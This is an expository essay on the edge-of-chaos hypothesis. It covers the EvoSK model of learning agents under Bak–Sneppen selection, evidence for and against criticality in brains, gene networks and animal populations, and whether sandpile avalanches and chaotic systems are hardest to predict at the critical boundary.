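Lesmana, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organization to the Edge of Ergodicity Breaking in a Complex Adaptive System*, combined the Bak–Sneppen rule with agents that learn. Their model, EvoSK, has 256 agents, and each chooses +1 or −1 at every step. Each pair of agents has a fixed random coupling, J. If it is positive, both gain by choosing the same action, and if it is negative, both gain by choosing different ones. The reward of agent i is

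Rᵢ = aᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼaⱼ

where aᵢ is the agent's action. It is usually impossible to satisfy every pair. For example, if A and B should match, and B and C should match, but A and C should differ, at least one pair will lose.

The learning rule comes from earlier work on learning in games. Each agent keeps an estimate, Q, of how well +1 has been paying, and updates it at every step:

Qᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − α)Qᵢ(t) + α Σⱼ Jᵢⱼaⱼ(t)

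The memory parameter, α, is close to 0 for agents with long memories and close to 1 for agents that forget quickly. An agent chooses +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2Q/T)), where T is its noise level. Noise lets agents try actions that look worse. With Q = 0.5, for instance, an agent chooses +1 more than 99.99% of the time if T is 0.1, but only 62% of the time if T is 2.

The program then removes the agent with the lowest estimate for the action it has just taken and replaces it with a new agent that has Q = 0 and a noise level drawn at random between 0 and 2. Agents with some noise levels last longer than others, so selection can change the population's noise levels, which determine how far the population is from the boundary.

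### Where the population settles

Lesmana and colleagues looked for a boundary between two regimes by fixing a population's noise levels, running it several times without replacement, and comparing the range of average rewards in each run. When noise is high, all the runs end up with the same range, whatever happened early on. Physicists call such a system ergodic. When noise is low, each run freezes into its own pattern. The boundary between these regimes is the edge of ergodicity breaking.

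They also tested directly for order and chaos by running two copies of a population with identical random numbers, changing one action in one copy, and counting how many agents then acted differently. At α = 0.75, with the same noise level for every agent, σ was 0.70 at T = 0.05 and 1.28 at T = 1.4. It reached 1 at T ≈ 0.30, within the range where ergodicity breaks down, so this boundary is also an edge of chaos.

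The learning rule explains why the two boundaries coincide. A small difference in agent j's estimate changes its average action in proportion to its responsiveness, χⱼ. That in turn changes the other agents' estimates:

δQᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − α)δQᵢ(t) + α Σⱼ Jᵢⱼχⱼ δQⱼ(t)

An agent that nearly always chooses the same action has a χ close to 0 and passes on almost nothing. Lesmana and colleagues show that σ is approximately the factor by which the fastest-growing pattern of differences is multiplied at each step. Frozen patterns are stable when this factor is below 1, so each run can keep its own, and all are unstable when it is above 1. Computed this way, σ reaches 1 at T = 0.28, close to the 0.30 from the paired runs.

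With selection switched on, the position of the evolved population depended on memory:

| α | Position | Avalanche sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | close to the frozen regime | no clear power law |
| 0.5 | at the edge | exponent about −1.85 |
| 0.75 | at the edge | exponent about −1.58 |
| 0.9 | close to the noisy regime | no clear power law |

The populations were at the edge for α between 0.5 and 0.8. Theory predicts an exponent of −1.5 when σ is 1. Lesmana and colleagues attribute the steeper value at α = 0.5 to the small population and their definition of an avalanche. An avalanche began when the lowest fitness in the population fell by more than a threshold, and they chose the threshold that gave the steadiest power law. The exponent is therefore weaker evidence than the paired runs.

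Drift doesn't explain where the populations settled. When the program removed a random agent instead of the worst one, the average noise level stayed at 1.007, near the middle of the range from 0 to 2. The average reward was 0.85, compared with about 1.46 under selection. Random choices earn an average of 0, and the best possible score in a very large population is about 1.53.

### Does the edge make the population better?

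The evolved population earned slightly more than the best population in which every agent had the same fixed noise level and none were replaced. In this comparison, its average reward was 1.45, while the figures of Lesmana and colleagues imply about 1.44 for a uniform noise level of 0.30.

They also copied the evolved noise levels into a population in which no agents were replaced, and it did worse than the best uniform population. So the extra reward comes from continually replacing the worst agent, not from the noise levels alone. They suggest the many low-noise agents preserve good arrangements while a few noisy newcomers look for better ones, and selection removes most of the noisy agents before they do much harm.

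Even so, the best uniform noise level was close to the edge. In this task, agents that are too orderly stick with a poor arrangement, while too much noise prevents them from keeping a good one. This result gives the computation claim some support, although it concerns success at only one kind of task.

### Why the critical state attracts

Lesmana and colleagues attribute the result to a balance between selection and mutation. At every step, one agent leaves and another arrives. Newcomers' noise levels are evenly spread, so in a steady population those of the departing agents must be too. This held to within 1.4% at α = 0.75. Low-noise agents rarely do worst, so they accumulate. Those with the least noise last about 3,000 steps on average, while those with noise levels above 0.8 last about seven.

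For the balance to hold, even the low-noise agents must eventually leave as fast as they arrive. Such an agent has settled on an action that suits the others' choices. It becomes the worst agent only if a large share of the population changes its actions. Whether that can happen depends on σ:

- If σ is below 1, avalanches that large are exponentially rare, so low-noise agents almost never leave.
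- If σ is above 1, large avalanches are common, but so many noisy agents are doing badly at any moment that one of them is nearly always the worst. The low-noise agents survive and accumulate.
- If σ is close to 1, large avalanches are uncommon but not negligible, and the noisy agents fluctuate less. A low-noise agent whose action no longer suits the others is then likely to be the worst, and the program removes it.

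A steady balance is therefore possible only near the critical state. The argument also explains why a chaotic population moves toward that state, since low-noise agents accumulate and make it more orderly. It is less convincing for a population that starts out ordered, because if low-noise agents can't leave, they should accumulate there too and make it even more orderly.

In the simulations, populations that started with noise levels between 0 and 0.3, between 0 and 2, or between 1.4 and 2 all ended with σ at about 0.95. A population that started between 0 and 0.06 stayed frozen, with σ at about 0.85, even after 400,000 replacements. A sandpile, by contrast, approaches its critical state from any starting point.

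The evolved population is also slightly ordered rather than exactly critical. The theory predicts this for small populations, and σ rose with population size, from 0.88 with 128 agents to about 1.01 with 2,048 or more.

### How far the EvoSK result extends

Lesmana and colleagues argue that the same balance should appear wherever selection always removes the worst agent, newcomers of every type keep arriving, and only large avalanches can dislodge some agents. The result also held when newcomers copied the fittest agent, or inherited noise levels from successful parents with small mutations, instead of starting from scratch. These versions are closer to biological evolution than the Bak–Sneppen rule, because a useful trait can pass from parent to offspring.

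But the agents' interests are unusually well aligned. The couplings are symmetric (Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ), so when an agent switches to an action that raises its own reward, the others' combined reward rises by the same amount, as long as they don't change their own actions. All the agents therefore share one energy function, which falls whenever one of them improves its own reward in this way. Removing the worst agent amounts to repairing the weakest part of a shared solution. A predator and its prey share no such function, because what helps one harms the other, so the explanation for the high rewards would not apply to them.

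Selection in EvoSK is also as strict as possible, because the worst of the 256 agents is always the one removed. This leads to the edge of chaos, while removing a random agent does not. These experiments don't settle what happens when poor agents are only somewhat more likely to be removed.

Another limit is that every agent in EvoSK has the same fixed memory length, which strongly affects where the population settles. Selection adjusts the noise but can't correct a memory that is too long or too short.

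### What selection rewards

In other models, the outcome depends on what the agents are selected to do. *Information-based fitness and the emergence of criticality in living systems* (2013) and its sequel, *Cooperation, competition and the emergence of criticality in communities of adaptive systems* (2015), describe individuals whose internal networks could represent genes or nerve cells. Each individual tries to imitate the others, and the community moves toward the critical point of these networks, where small differences in a network's parameters produce large differences in its state.

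In these simulations, the distance from the edge of chaos can evolve, and it shrinks as predicted. However, the individuals succeed by representing one another well, a task that favours networks capable of many different states. An organism that survives by doing something simpler may have no use for such a network, as Shalizi's objection to the evolution claim suggests.

*When to be critical?* (2023) tested this dependence on the task. Its simulated agents search for food, and the units in their neural networks have two states, like the atoms in the simple model of a magnet. Evolution can move the networks toward order or chaos. Agents with a hard task evolved closer to the critical state, while those with a simple task ended up further into the ordered side. A genetic algorithm and another evolutionary method gave the same result.

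Agents whose ancestors started near the critical state kept their fitness when their lifespan changed, and random changes to their genes reduced it only gradually. Agents descended from ordered ancestors could reach the same fitness, but they often failed when their lifespan changed, and genetic changes harmed them drastically. Selection would therefore be more likely to favour the critical state in a changing environment than in a stable one.

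### Critical agents and critical groups

Selection could bring each agent to its own critical state without making the group critical. In *Emergent Macro-Criticality from Micro-Critical Agents*, Bessone and Plantec (2026) simulated 256 stationary agents that signal to one another with lights. Each agent contains 64 artificial neurons, and an active neuron has the same small chance of activating each of the others. That chance determines the agent's own branching ratio. Each agent sees lights within a certain radius, and its neurons determine whether its own light is on.

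Bessone and Plantec turned on one light and measured the avalanches that followed. For three radii, they looked for the setting at which the group's avalanches most resembled those of a critical branching process. The table converts their settings to σ for a single agent and gives the average number of neighbours it can see:

| Radius | Visible neighbours | σ within each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 3 | 1.23 |
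| 50 | 6 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.98 |

For a group to be nearly critical, each agent has to be well above its own critical value if it has few neighbours, because signals spread poorly between agents, and slightly below that value if it has many. Agents somewhat on the ordered side produced nearly critical groups over the widest range of connections.

These comparisons rest only on the shape of the avalanche distributions. At a radius of 35, the agents form separate clusters, so an avalanche can look critical even though it can't reach the whole group. The agents also don't learn or evolve, so the experiment can't show which settings selection would favour.

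It does show that the boundary for a group depends on both the agents and who interacts with whom. EvoSK is consistent with this, since most of its agents are nearly frozen even when the population is near its critical state, and avalanches spread through a few responsive agents.

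## Measurements of brains, gene networks and animal populations

If selection moves living things to the edge of chaos, brains, cells and populations should be close to it. But a critical state could also be a by-product of something else, such as how neurons use energy, or the measurements could make a system look critical when it isn't.

### The first neuronal avalanches

In 2003, the neuroscientists John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz reported avalanches in brain tissue. They kept slices of rat cortex alive for about four weeks on a grid of 60 electrodes, each picking up the combined activity of nearby neurons. They then recorded the spontaneous activity of seven slices for a total of 70 hours.

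Beggs and Plenz divided time into bins, usually of about 4 milliseconds. They defined an avalanche as an unbroken run of bins with activity, and its size as the number of electrodes activated. Sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 1.5, so avalanches of ten electrodes were about a thirtieth as common as avalanches of one. The power law broke down at sizes near 60 electrodes. When they analysed only 30 or 15 electrodes, it broke down near those numbers instead, which suggests that the size of the grid set the limit.

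They estimated the branching ratio, σ, by comparing the number of active electrodes in an avalanche's first two bins. It was 1.04 for avalanches that began at one electrode and 0.90 for those that began at several. Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra (2026) explain in *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* that both the exponent and σ match a critical branching process, in which σ = 1. A drug that blocks inhibition between neurons destroyed the power law and left mostly very small and very large avalanches. The power law returned after the drug washed out.

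Beggs and Plenz also simulated small layered networks and found that these passed the most information from input to output when σ was close to 1. This supports the computation claim for one simple task.

However, the results depend on the bin width. Suppose electrodes become active at 0, 3, 9 and 11 milliseconds. With 1-millisecond bins, these are four avalanches of one electrode each. With 4-millisecond bins, they are two avalanches of two, and with 8-millisecond bins, a single avalanche of four. Beggs and Plenz reasonably chose about 4 milliseconds because it was the average interval between one event and the next anywhere on the grid. Other widths gave other exponents and other values of σ. Sipling and colleagues add that many later studies found exponents other than 1.5, and that the values often depend on the bin width and on how strong a signal has to be to count.

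### Power laws without a critical state

In *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, Touboul and Destexhe (2015) produced similar avalanches in a simulated network that was not critical. Its neurons either excite or inhibit one another, and inhibition dominates. When activity spreads, it triggers so much inhibition that the network falls silent, so activity comes in bursts of very different lengths. The exponents were 1.42 for avalanche size and 2.11 for duration, close to the 1.5 and 2 of a critical branching process.

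The power laws appeared throughout the range of settings that produced this kind of activity, not only near a transition. The network also recovered from disturbances within milliseconds, whereas a critical network would recover slowly.

Touboul and Destexhe then replaced the neurons with units that fired randomly and independently, and found the same power laws. None of these units could activate another, so the system had no avalanches in the sense of one change causing the next. Similarly, an observer could calculate a branching ratio by counting the umbrellas that go up each minute when it rains, although no umbrella makes another go up.

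A shared outside influence could have the same effect in a real brain. In *Neural criticality from effective latent variables*, Morrell, Nemenman and Sederberg (2023) found that simulated neurons produce the avalanche statistics of a critical state when they respond to signals that the observer does not record, even if the model is not adjusted to a special value.

Sipling and colleagues propose another explanation, based on energy. Neurons use up resources when they fire and recover them much more slowly. In one model they cite, avalanches followed power laws over a more than threefold range of recovery times. A sandpile also combines slow and fast processes, but it has a single critical density, whereas the model's power laws occur across a broad region. A brain could therefore show power laws without having been tuned to a boundary. Sipling and colleagues suggest testing this on living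 tissue with a chemical that slows energy production. Slower recovery should soon destroy the power law if the tissue is at a critical point, but not if it is inside a broad region.

Some recordings show no power law. Touboul and Destexhe cite an analysis of the cortex of cats, monkeys and humans in which a combination of two exponential curves fitted the data best.

### Tests that go beyond a single power law

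A stricter test compares three exponents. Suppose that the frequency of avalanches falls with size as s^(−τ) and with duration as t^(−τ′), and that avalanches of duration t have an average size proportional to t^γ. The exponents should then satisfy

γ = (τ′ − 1)/(τ − 1)

This follows from counting the same avalanches in two ways. If size depends closely on duration, the avalanches that last longer than t are also those larger than about t^γ. The share lasting longer than t is proportional to t^(−(τ′ − 1)), and the share larger than t^γ is proportional to t^(−γ(τ − 1)). The two shares can be equal for every t only if the exponents match.

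| | τ | τ′ | Predicted γ | Actual γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical branching process | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Touboul and Destexhe's network | 1.42 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 1.50 |

The simulated network failed this test, although each of its power laws looked convincing on its own. In *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019), a news release from Washington University in St. Louis, the neuroscientist Keith Hengen said the relation was so far "the only true signature of criticality".

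But the derivation doesn't require a critical state, only power laws and a close link between size and duration. Sipling and colleagues cite several non-critical systems that satisfy the relation. Experimenters usually fit their power laws only up to some maximum size and duration, because very large avalanches are rare and recordings are limited. When Touboul and Destexhe later fitted their simulated avalanches from the network in the table this way, the exponents also satisfied the relation for a range of cutoffs.

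Real brains do not consistently show the relation either. Quanta Magazine (2019) reported that a team found it in anaesthetised rats, but that data from awake mice were mostly away from the critical point. Two of the researchers, Copelli and Carelli, acknowledged that the mouse data were a problem for the idea that brains tend to stay near the critical point. They cautioned that they had not run the mouse experiment themselves and that poor sleep could have affected the animals.

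Disturbing the neurons may be more informative than watching them. A brief disturbance should fade slowly if the neurons' own connections make them critical, but quickly if they are only following a critical signal from elsewhere, because the disturbance doesn't change that signal. *Responses to transient perturbation can distinguish intrinsic from latent criticality* (2025) demonstrates this kind of approach in a model of neurons that receive outside input.

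### Measuring the distance from the critical state

In *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, Hengen and Shew (2025) argue that healthy brains tune themselves toward a critical state. From a meta-analysis of 143 datasets published between 2003 and 2024, they concluded that the long controversy over these results came from a simple methodological choice unrelated to what the brain is doing. In an interview, *Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew explore criticality and cognition* (Middlebrooks, 2025), they said that repeating many of the earlier studies with newer methods would probably show brains at or near criticality. Shew added that those studies tested whether a brain was exactly critical, which it never is, when they should have measured how far it was from criticality.

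Sooter, Fontenele and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and measuring proximity to criticality based on univariate time series*, a group that includes Hengen and Shew, developed a way to measure this distance. They fit a model in which the current level of activity, x, depends on earlier levels plus noise. In the simplest case,

x(t) = φx(t − 1) + noise

A disturbance shrinks by half in about 7 steps if φ is 0.9 and in about 69 steps if φ is 0.99. If φ is 1, the disturbance never fades and the model is critical. Models that also use earlier values have several coefficients, and they are critical when the coefficients add up to 1. The distance from criticality is the rate, in bits per unit of time, at which new data would provide evidence that they came from the fitted model and not from the most similar critical one.

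With this method, Sooter and colleagues found that the cortex of mice and rats was closest to criticality when the animals were awake and moved away from it during sleep. This fits the idea that a critical state is useful, since an awake animal has more to respond to. However, the method uses a single series of measurements, such as the total activity of a group of neurons, and slow fluctuations in that series can also arise because the neurons are following a slowly changing outside signal.

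Different measures can also disagree about the same brain. Hengen told Middlebrooks that in very young ferrets, the visual cortex produces bursts of activity separated by long silences. The bursts look critical when researchers analyse them as avalanches, which leaves out the silences, but the whole recording does not look critical until just before the animals' eyes open. Distance from the critical point can also vary within a brain. In *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality*, Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (2026) recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice and found that, among overlapping groups of neurons, those linked to arousal were closest to the critical point.

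### Does a brain benefit from being near the boundary?

Hengen told Middlebrooks that criticality is an "endpoint of evolution" because brains have to learn things no genome could anticipate. He and Shew gave several examples. In ferrets that watched the same moving pattern for hours, distance from criticality beforehand accounted for 99% of the variation in how much the visual cortex adapted. In another experiment, Hengen's laboratory altered the sleep of mice in a way that strengthened near-critical activity, and the mice learned to hunt cockroaches in about a fifth of the usual time.

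The first result is a correlation, and the second could arise because better sleep improves learning, even if criticality plays no part. Both results also concern learning within one lifetime. Selection could have moved brains toward the boundary only if differences in their distance from it were heritable and affected how many offspring animals had.

Hengen and Shew do not think the critical state is best for everything. When a rat has pressed a lever thousands of times, its brain activity moves away from criticality during the press and returns afterwards. Shew also cited work on brain-like computer chips in which criticality did not help with very simple calculations. Similarly, the simulated foragers described earlier evolved closer to the critical state when their task was hard.

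There is evidence that brains return to something like a critical state after a disturbance. When researchers deprived animals of sight in one eye, the power laws in the visual cortex disappeared and then recovered over about a day. WashU presented this as the brain tuning itself to criticality. Sipling and colleagues reply that their energy explanation also predicts a delay, because the slow resources must build up again before the power laws can reappear.

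The critical state could also be a by-product of selection for something else. *Signatures of criticality in efficient coding networks* describes a simulated network designed, without reference to criticality, to represent its input as efficiently as possible. When its coding was most efficient, its avalanches followed power laws and satisfied the relation between exponents. If brains work the same way, selection for efficient coding would produce these signatures even if criticality itself gave no advantage. This would still fit a version of the claim that systems evolve toward the boundary, because selection would lead to it whenever the best solution was there. It would not support the idea that the boundary is good for adaptive systems in general.

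### Gene networks

Kauffman's gene-switch models make the question easier to state for cells. Each gene is on or off, and a rule sets its next state from the states of the genes that regulate it. A rule's sensitivity is the average number of its inputs that would change the result if we flipped them one at a time. Averaged over all genes, sensitivity is the average number of genes that change at the next step when we flip one gene, so it corresponds to σ and has the same critical value of 1.

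Here are four possible rules for a gene with two inputs, A and B:

| The gene turns on if | Share of input patterns that turn it on | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are both on | 1/4 | 1 |
| at least one is on | 3/4 | 1 |
| A is on, whatever B does | 1/2 | 1 |
| exactly one is on | 1/2 | 2 |

Under the first rule, flipping A changes the gene's state only when B is on, which is half the time. The same is true of flipping B, so the sensitivity is ½ + ½, or 1. The last two rules have the same number of inputs and turn the gene on equally often, yet one has twice the sensitivity of the other. Counting entries in a rule table can therefore be misleading, as it was with λ. Both the wiring and the rules affect criticality (*Logic and connectivity jointly determine criticality in biological gene regulatory networks*, 2018).

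*Ensembles, Dynamics, and Cell Types* (2019), which revisits Kauffman's original 1969 model, cites a study of 67 models of real cell networks as good evidence that such networks are critical. It also cites experiments on mutant yeast, in which mutations set off avalanches of changes in gene activity. Earlier analyses found that these avalanches followed a power law with an exponent of 1.5, but a larger dataset of 1,200 mutants suggested that yeast is slightly on the ordered side. The paper tentatively concludes that gene networks are "critical or slightly subcritical", close to where Kauffman placed them in 1991.

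The yeast results come from living cells, but their power law has the same weakness as the power laws from brains. The 67 models avoid that problem because researchers can calculate sensitivity directly from the rules. But three of the four rules in the table have a sensitivity of exactly 1, and they are also the easiest to describe in words. If genes mostly follow such rules because of how molecules bind to DNA, their networks will be near the boundary without selection for it. If the biologists who build the models prefer simple rules when the data are incomplete, the models could be closer to the boundary than the cells are.

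A fair comparison would therefore be with random networks that have the same wiring and equally simple rules. If their sensitivity is also close to 1, sensitivity alone is not evidence of selection for criticality. Comparing with rules drawn at random from all possible rules is a much weaker test. The average sensitivity of those rules is half the number of inputs, or 2 for genes with four inputs, so almost any preference for simple rules would bring a network closer to 1.

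Miguel Muñoz (2017), in *Colloquium*, describes how a critical gene network might benefit from balancing reliable behaviour against the ability to respond to its surroundings and, over longer periods, robustness against the ability to evolve. But Muñoz adds that researchers still need to clarify how adaptation or evolution would bring biological networks close to the critical state.

### Animal populations and the evolution of stability

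Populations can be chaotic too, because a large generation may exhaust its food and be followed by a small one, which then has plenty to eat. According to *Chaos in disease outbreaks among prey*, ecologists long thought chaos unlikely in nature, and some rejected models because they behaved chaotically. That view has gradually changed. The paper's model of a predator, two kinds of prey and a disease that infects one kind of prey can become chaotic.

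Other work suggests that chaos can arise without unusual conditions. In *Chaotic turnover of rare and abundant species*, Mallmin, Traulsen and De Monte (2024) simulated communities with randomly chosen interactions between species. When the interactions were strong and immigration prevented extinction, chaos was the usual outcome, and different species became common in turn. The pattern of common and rare species resembled that of marine plankton, but this doesn't show that real plankton populations fluctuate chaotically.

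*Asymmetric interactions and feast–famine cycles drive chaos in microbial populations* reports chaos in laboratory populations of just two types of the bacterium *E. coli*, which repeatedly received fresh food and then ran out of it. The analysis combined experiments with a model that did not include evolution, so competition and a regular cycle of plenty and hunger were enough to produce chaos without selection.

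Whether selection makes populations more or less stable depends on which traits change together. The Ricker model, first used for fish, shows why. If N is the size of the population, then

N(t + 1) = N(t)e^(r − aN(t))

where r is how fast the animals reproduce without crowding and a is how much each extra animal reduces reproduction. The population settles to a constant size when r is between 0 and 2. Above 2 it fluctuates in regular cycles, and for most values above about 2.69 it is chaotic.

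If a population neither dies out nor grows without limit, its exponent must average zero, so its average size is r/a. A few mutants with different values, r′ and a′, would have an exponent that averages r′ − a′(r/a), so they spread if r′/a′ is greater than r/a. Selection therefore favours a high r/a, while stability depends only on r.

A chaotic population with r = 2.8 and a = 1 has a ratio of 2.8. A mutant with r = 3 and a = 1 has a ratio of 3, so it spreads, and the population remains chaotic. A mutant with r = 1.8 and a = 0.6 also has a ratio of 3 and spreads, but the population then settles to a steady size. In this model, selection does not push populations toward the boundary itself. A population would stop there only if the trade-off between fast reproduction and tolerance of crowding happened to make the ratio highest at that value of r.

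Extinction could add a pressure toward stability. At r = 2.8, the population can fall to about a twelfth of its average size, and at r = 3, to about a thirtieth. Small populations might die out at such low points, leaving more stable ones to take over their territory. But this selection acts between populations, and it would have to outweigh the advantage of fast-reproducing individuals within each one.

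## Whether prediction is hardest at the boundary

Which regime is hardest to predict depends on the question. A chaotic animal population can be forecast for only a few generations, because small errors in the count keep growing. This seems to contradict the claim that prediction is hardest at the edge of chaos, not beyond it in the chaotic regime. But a forecaster may not need the exact future state, and may instead ask how large the next avalanche will be, whether there is a quicker method than running the system, or how much of the past one has to remember.

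### Forecasting the exact state

In a chaotic system, an initial error d₀ grows to about d₀e^(Λt) after t steps. The forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest that the forecaster can tolerate, D. Setting d₀e^(Λt) equal to D and solving for t gives the forecast horizon:

t ≈ (1/Λ) ln(D/d₀)

Suppose the initial error is one millionth and the tolerance is 0.1. The error can then grow by a factor of 100,000, whose natural logarithm is about 11.5:

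| Growth rate, Λ | Horizon, in steps | Horizon if the first measurement is 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 115 | 184 |
| 0.01 | 1,151 | 1,842 |

Measured by forecast horizon, prediction is harder deep in chaos than at the boundary. The horizon gets longer as the Lyapunov exponent Λ falls toward zero, and on the ordered side errors shrink, so forecasts stay accurate indefinitely.

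The formula doesn't apply at the boundary, where Λ is zero. Errors can still grow there, but more slowly than exponentially, as in Bak and Chen's model fault, where they grew as a power of time. If an error grew in proportion to t², it would take 316 steps to reach the tolerance in this example. A measurement 1,000 times more accurate would make the horizon about 32 times as long, whereas in chaos it would only add a fixed number of steps.

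How far ahead we can forecast a cellular automaton depends on how fast differences spread along the row. Suppose we know the 1,000 cells on each side of a given cell but nothing beyond them. If differences spread by one cell per step, we can forecast the middle cell for 1,000 steps. If they spread a tenth as fast, we can forecast it for 10,000. Packard found that the average speed was greatest in the middle of the λ scale, well inside the chaotic range, so prediction isn't hardest at the boundary here either.

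These horizons assume that nothing disturbs the system after the start. With constant noise, the comparison is less simple. In the model that Sooter and colleagues fitted to brain activity, each value is φ times the last one plus noise, and the critical state is at φ = 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, forecasts ten steps ahead do as follows:

| φ | Standard deviation of the series | Standard deviation of the forecast error | Share of the variance that the forecast explains |
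|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | almost none |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 82% |

Forecast errors are largest near the critical state, but the variation in the series increases even more than the errors do. Forecasts therefore have a much greater advantage over always guessing the average there than they do elsewhere.

### Forecasting the size of an avalanche

The size of the next avalanche is much harder to predict at the boundary. Suppose each change causes a random number of further changes, averaging σ. If a change has many chances to cause another, each with a small probability, this number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean.

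Each further change starts an avalanche of its own, with the same average size, m, as the original. So m = 1 + σm, which gives the familiar 1/(1 − σ). The variance, V, has two parts. The smaller avalanches vary in size, which contributes σV, and their number varies, which contributes σm². Solving V = σV + σm² gives

V = σ/(1 − σ)³

The spread therefore grows faster than the mean as σ approaches 1:

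| σ | Mean size | Standard deviation | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 995 | 2 |

At σ = 0.99, avalanches average 100 changes, but half of them stop after one or two. A forecast of 100 is therefore far too high most of the time, and a forecast of 2 misses every large avalanche.

Above σ = 1, avalanche size depends on the size of the system. In a system of a million randomly connected members, each of which can change only once, an avalanche at σ = 1.5 has a 58% chance of reaching about 58% of the members. Otherwise it usually ends after a few changes. At σ = 3, both figures are 94%. The standard deviation of avalanche size is 0.85 times the mean at σ = 1.5 and 0.25 times at σ = 3, compared with almost ten times at σ = 0.99.

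Uncertainty about an avalanche's size is greatest at the boundary relative to the average size, but in absolute numbers it can be greater above the boundary. At σ = 1.5 the standard deviation is about 290,000 members, because the avalanche could reach hundreds of thousands of them or almost none, and the forecaster can't tell which. Someone who needs to know how many homes will lose power might therefore prefer a grid close to the boundary to one moderately above it.

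### Warning signs before large avalanches

These figures apply to a forecaster who knows only σ. Someone watching a sandpile can also see where the grains are. In the original model, toppling follows a fixed rule, so anyone who also knew where the next grain would land could calculate the whole avalanche. The practical question is how well an observer can predict the avalanche from the current positions of the grains when the next one could land anywhere.

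Orzechowski, Sienkiewicz and Fronczak studied this in Manna's variant of the sandpile, on grids of up to 128 × 128 cells (*Beyond global density in a stochastic sandpile*, 2026). On the largest grid, they called an avalanche extreme if it had more than about 220,000 topplings, which happened roughly once in 380,000 grains. They scored each forecasting method by adding the share of extreme avalanches it missed to the share of quiet moments at which it raised an alarm. A perfect method scores 0, and one that never raises an alarm scores 1.

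Counting the grains alone gave a score of 0.17 on the largest grid, since fuller piles are more likely to have extreme avalanches. To test whether the arrangement of the grains also matters, Orzechowski and colleagues compared piles with the same number of grains. The contrast between a full centre and emptier edges tended to be stronger before an extreme avalanche. Given one pile that was about to have an extreme avalanche and one that was not, this contrast distinguished them correctly 92% to 97% of the time, depending on the size of the grid.

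Using the count and the contrast together reduced the score to 0.06 on the largest grid, about the same as that of a neural network given every cell as input. As a possible explanation, they hypothesize that an avalanche in an overloaded centre can grow larger because it has further to travel before its grains fall off the edge.

Even with a score this good, nearly all alarms would be false. If misses and false alarms contributed equally to the 0.06, the alarm would be on for about 3% of grains, or more than 11,000 grains for every extreme avalanche. The pile's state shows when an extreme avalanche is more likely, but it doesn't show which grain will set one off.

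Forecasting also works better for some piles than for others. Shah (2025), in *Prediction of Large Events in Directed Sandpiles*, analysed a pile that can be solved exactly because its grains only move downwards. Raising an alarm whenever this pile holds more grains than usual works better than raising alarms at random. Making the pile 16 times as tall halves that advantage, and the advantage disappears in the limit of an infinitely large pile.

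A second strategy is to ignore the grains and switch the alarm off for a fixed time after each large avalanche, because the avalanche has emptied that part of the pile. It keeps its advantage in piles of any size if the forecaster watches only one part. When the forecaster watches the whole pile, large avalanches in unrelated places hide the pattern, and the advantage in the simulations was only about a hundredth.

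Shah contrasts these results with earlier studies, where very large avalanches could be forecast in Manna's variant but apparently not in the original sandpile. In Manna's variant, forecasts based on the number of grains become almost perfect for avalanches larger than the usual maximum. But Shah thinks this has little practical use because those avalanches are so rare.

In an experiment with a real pile, described in *Avalanche prediction in Self-organized systems*, Ramos, Altshuler and Måløy (2008) dropped more than 55,000 steel beads, one at a time, between two glass plates and photographed the narrow pile after each drop. The pile held about 3,300 beads on average. The number that moved after a drop followed a power law with an exponent of 1.6 over most of its range. Large avalanches, of more than 100 beads, came about 26 drops apart on average, and their timing looked almost random.

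Beads in an orderly pile sit in a honeycomb pattern. In the photographs, this pattern became steadily less regular, on average, for about 50 drops before a large avalanche. Ramos and colleagues tested an alarm that was on whenever the pile was more disordered than it had been 50 drops earlier. It was on 51% of the time, and 62% of large avalanches happened while it was on. Adding a short alarm after each large avalanche, to allow for aftershocks, raised the share of large avalanches that happened during an alarm to 65%, with the alarm on half the time. An alarm switched on at random for half the time would have been on for 50% of them, so the improvement was modest.

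These results count against the common argument that a power law makes large events unpredictable in principle. *Scale Invariant Avalanches* (2011) challenges a different step in that argument by suggesting that earthquakes, granular piles, solar flares and stock markets are not truly critical, even though their avalanches follow power laws.

Testing whether prediction is hardest at the boundary requires comparing forecasts for the same system at different distances from it. Shnirman and Shapoval (2010), in *Variable predictability in deterministic dissipative sandpile*, come closest to this. They changed the original model so that grain loss depends on how avalanches spread, and activity then grows before strong events. Forecasts of those events worked best while the pile was subcritical and clearly worse while it was supercritical. This is consistent with predictability declining as a system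 moves away from the ordered side, but it doesn't show that predictability is lowest at the boundary.

A system's approach to the boundary can be easy to predict. According to *Precursors and prediction of catastrophic avalanches*, as the average height of a sandpile rises toward its critical value, the number of topplings, the time the pile takes to settle and the distance over which its cells affect one another all grow as power laws. An observer can extrapolate these curves to the height at which they would become infinite. This makes the transition easier to predict as the pile approaches it, even though individual avalanches become harder to predict.

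### Looking for a faster method than simulation

A forecaster who knows the rule and the exact starting state can always run the system and wait. Wolfram's version of the prediction claim was a conjecture that, for class 4 automata, there may be no faster way to find the outcome.

Computer scientists make this question precise by asking how much extra processors would speed up a prediction. One processor needs 999,999 additions to add up a million numbers. Half a million processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds. But extra processors don't help if each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before.

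The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class NC contains the problems that many processors working in parallel can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the size. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it quickly in parallel. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in P. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

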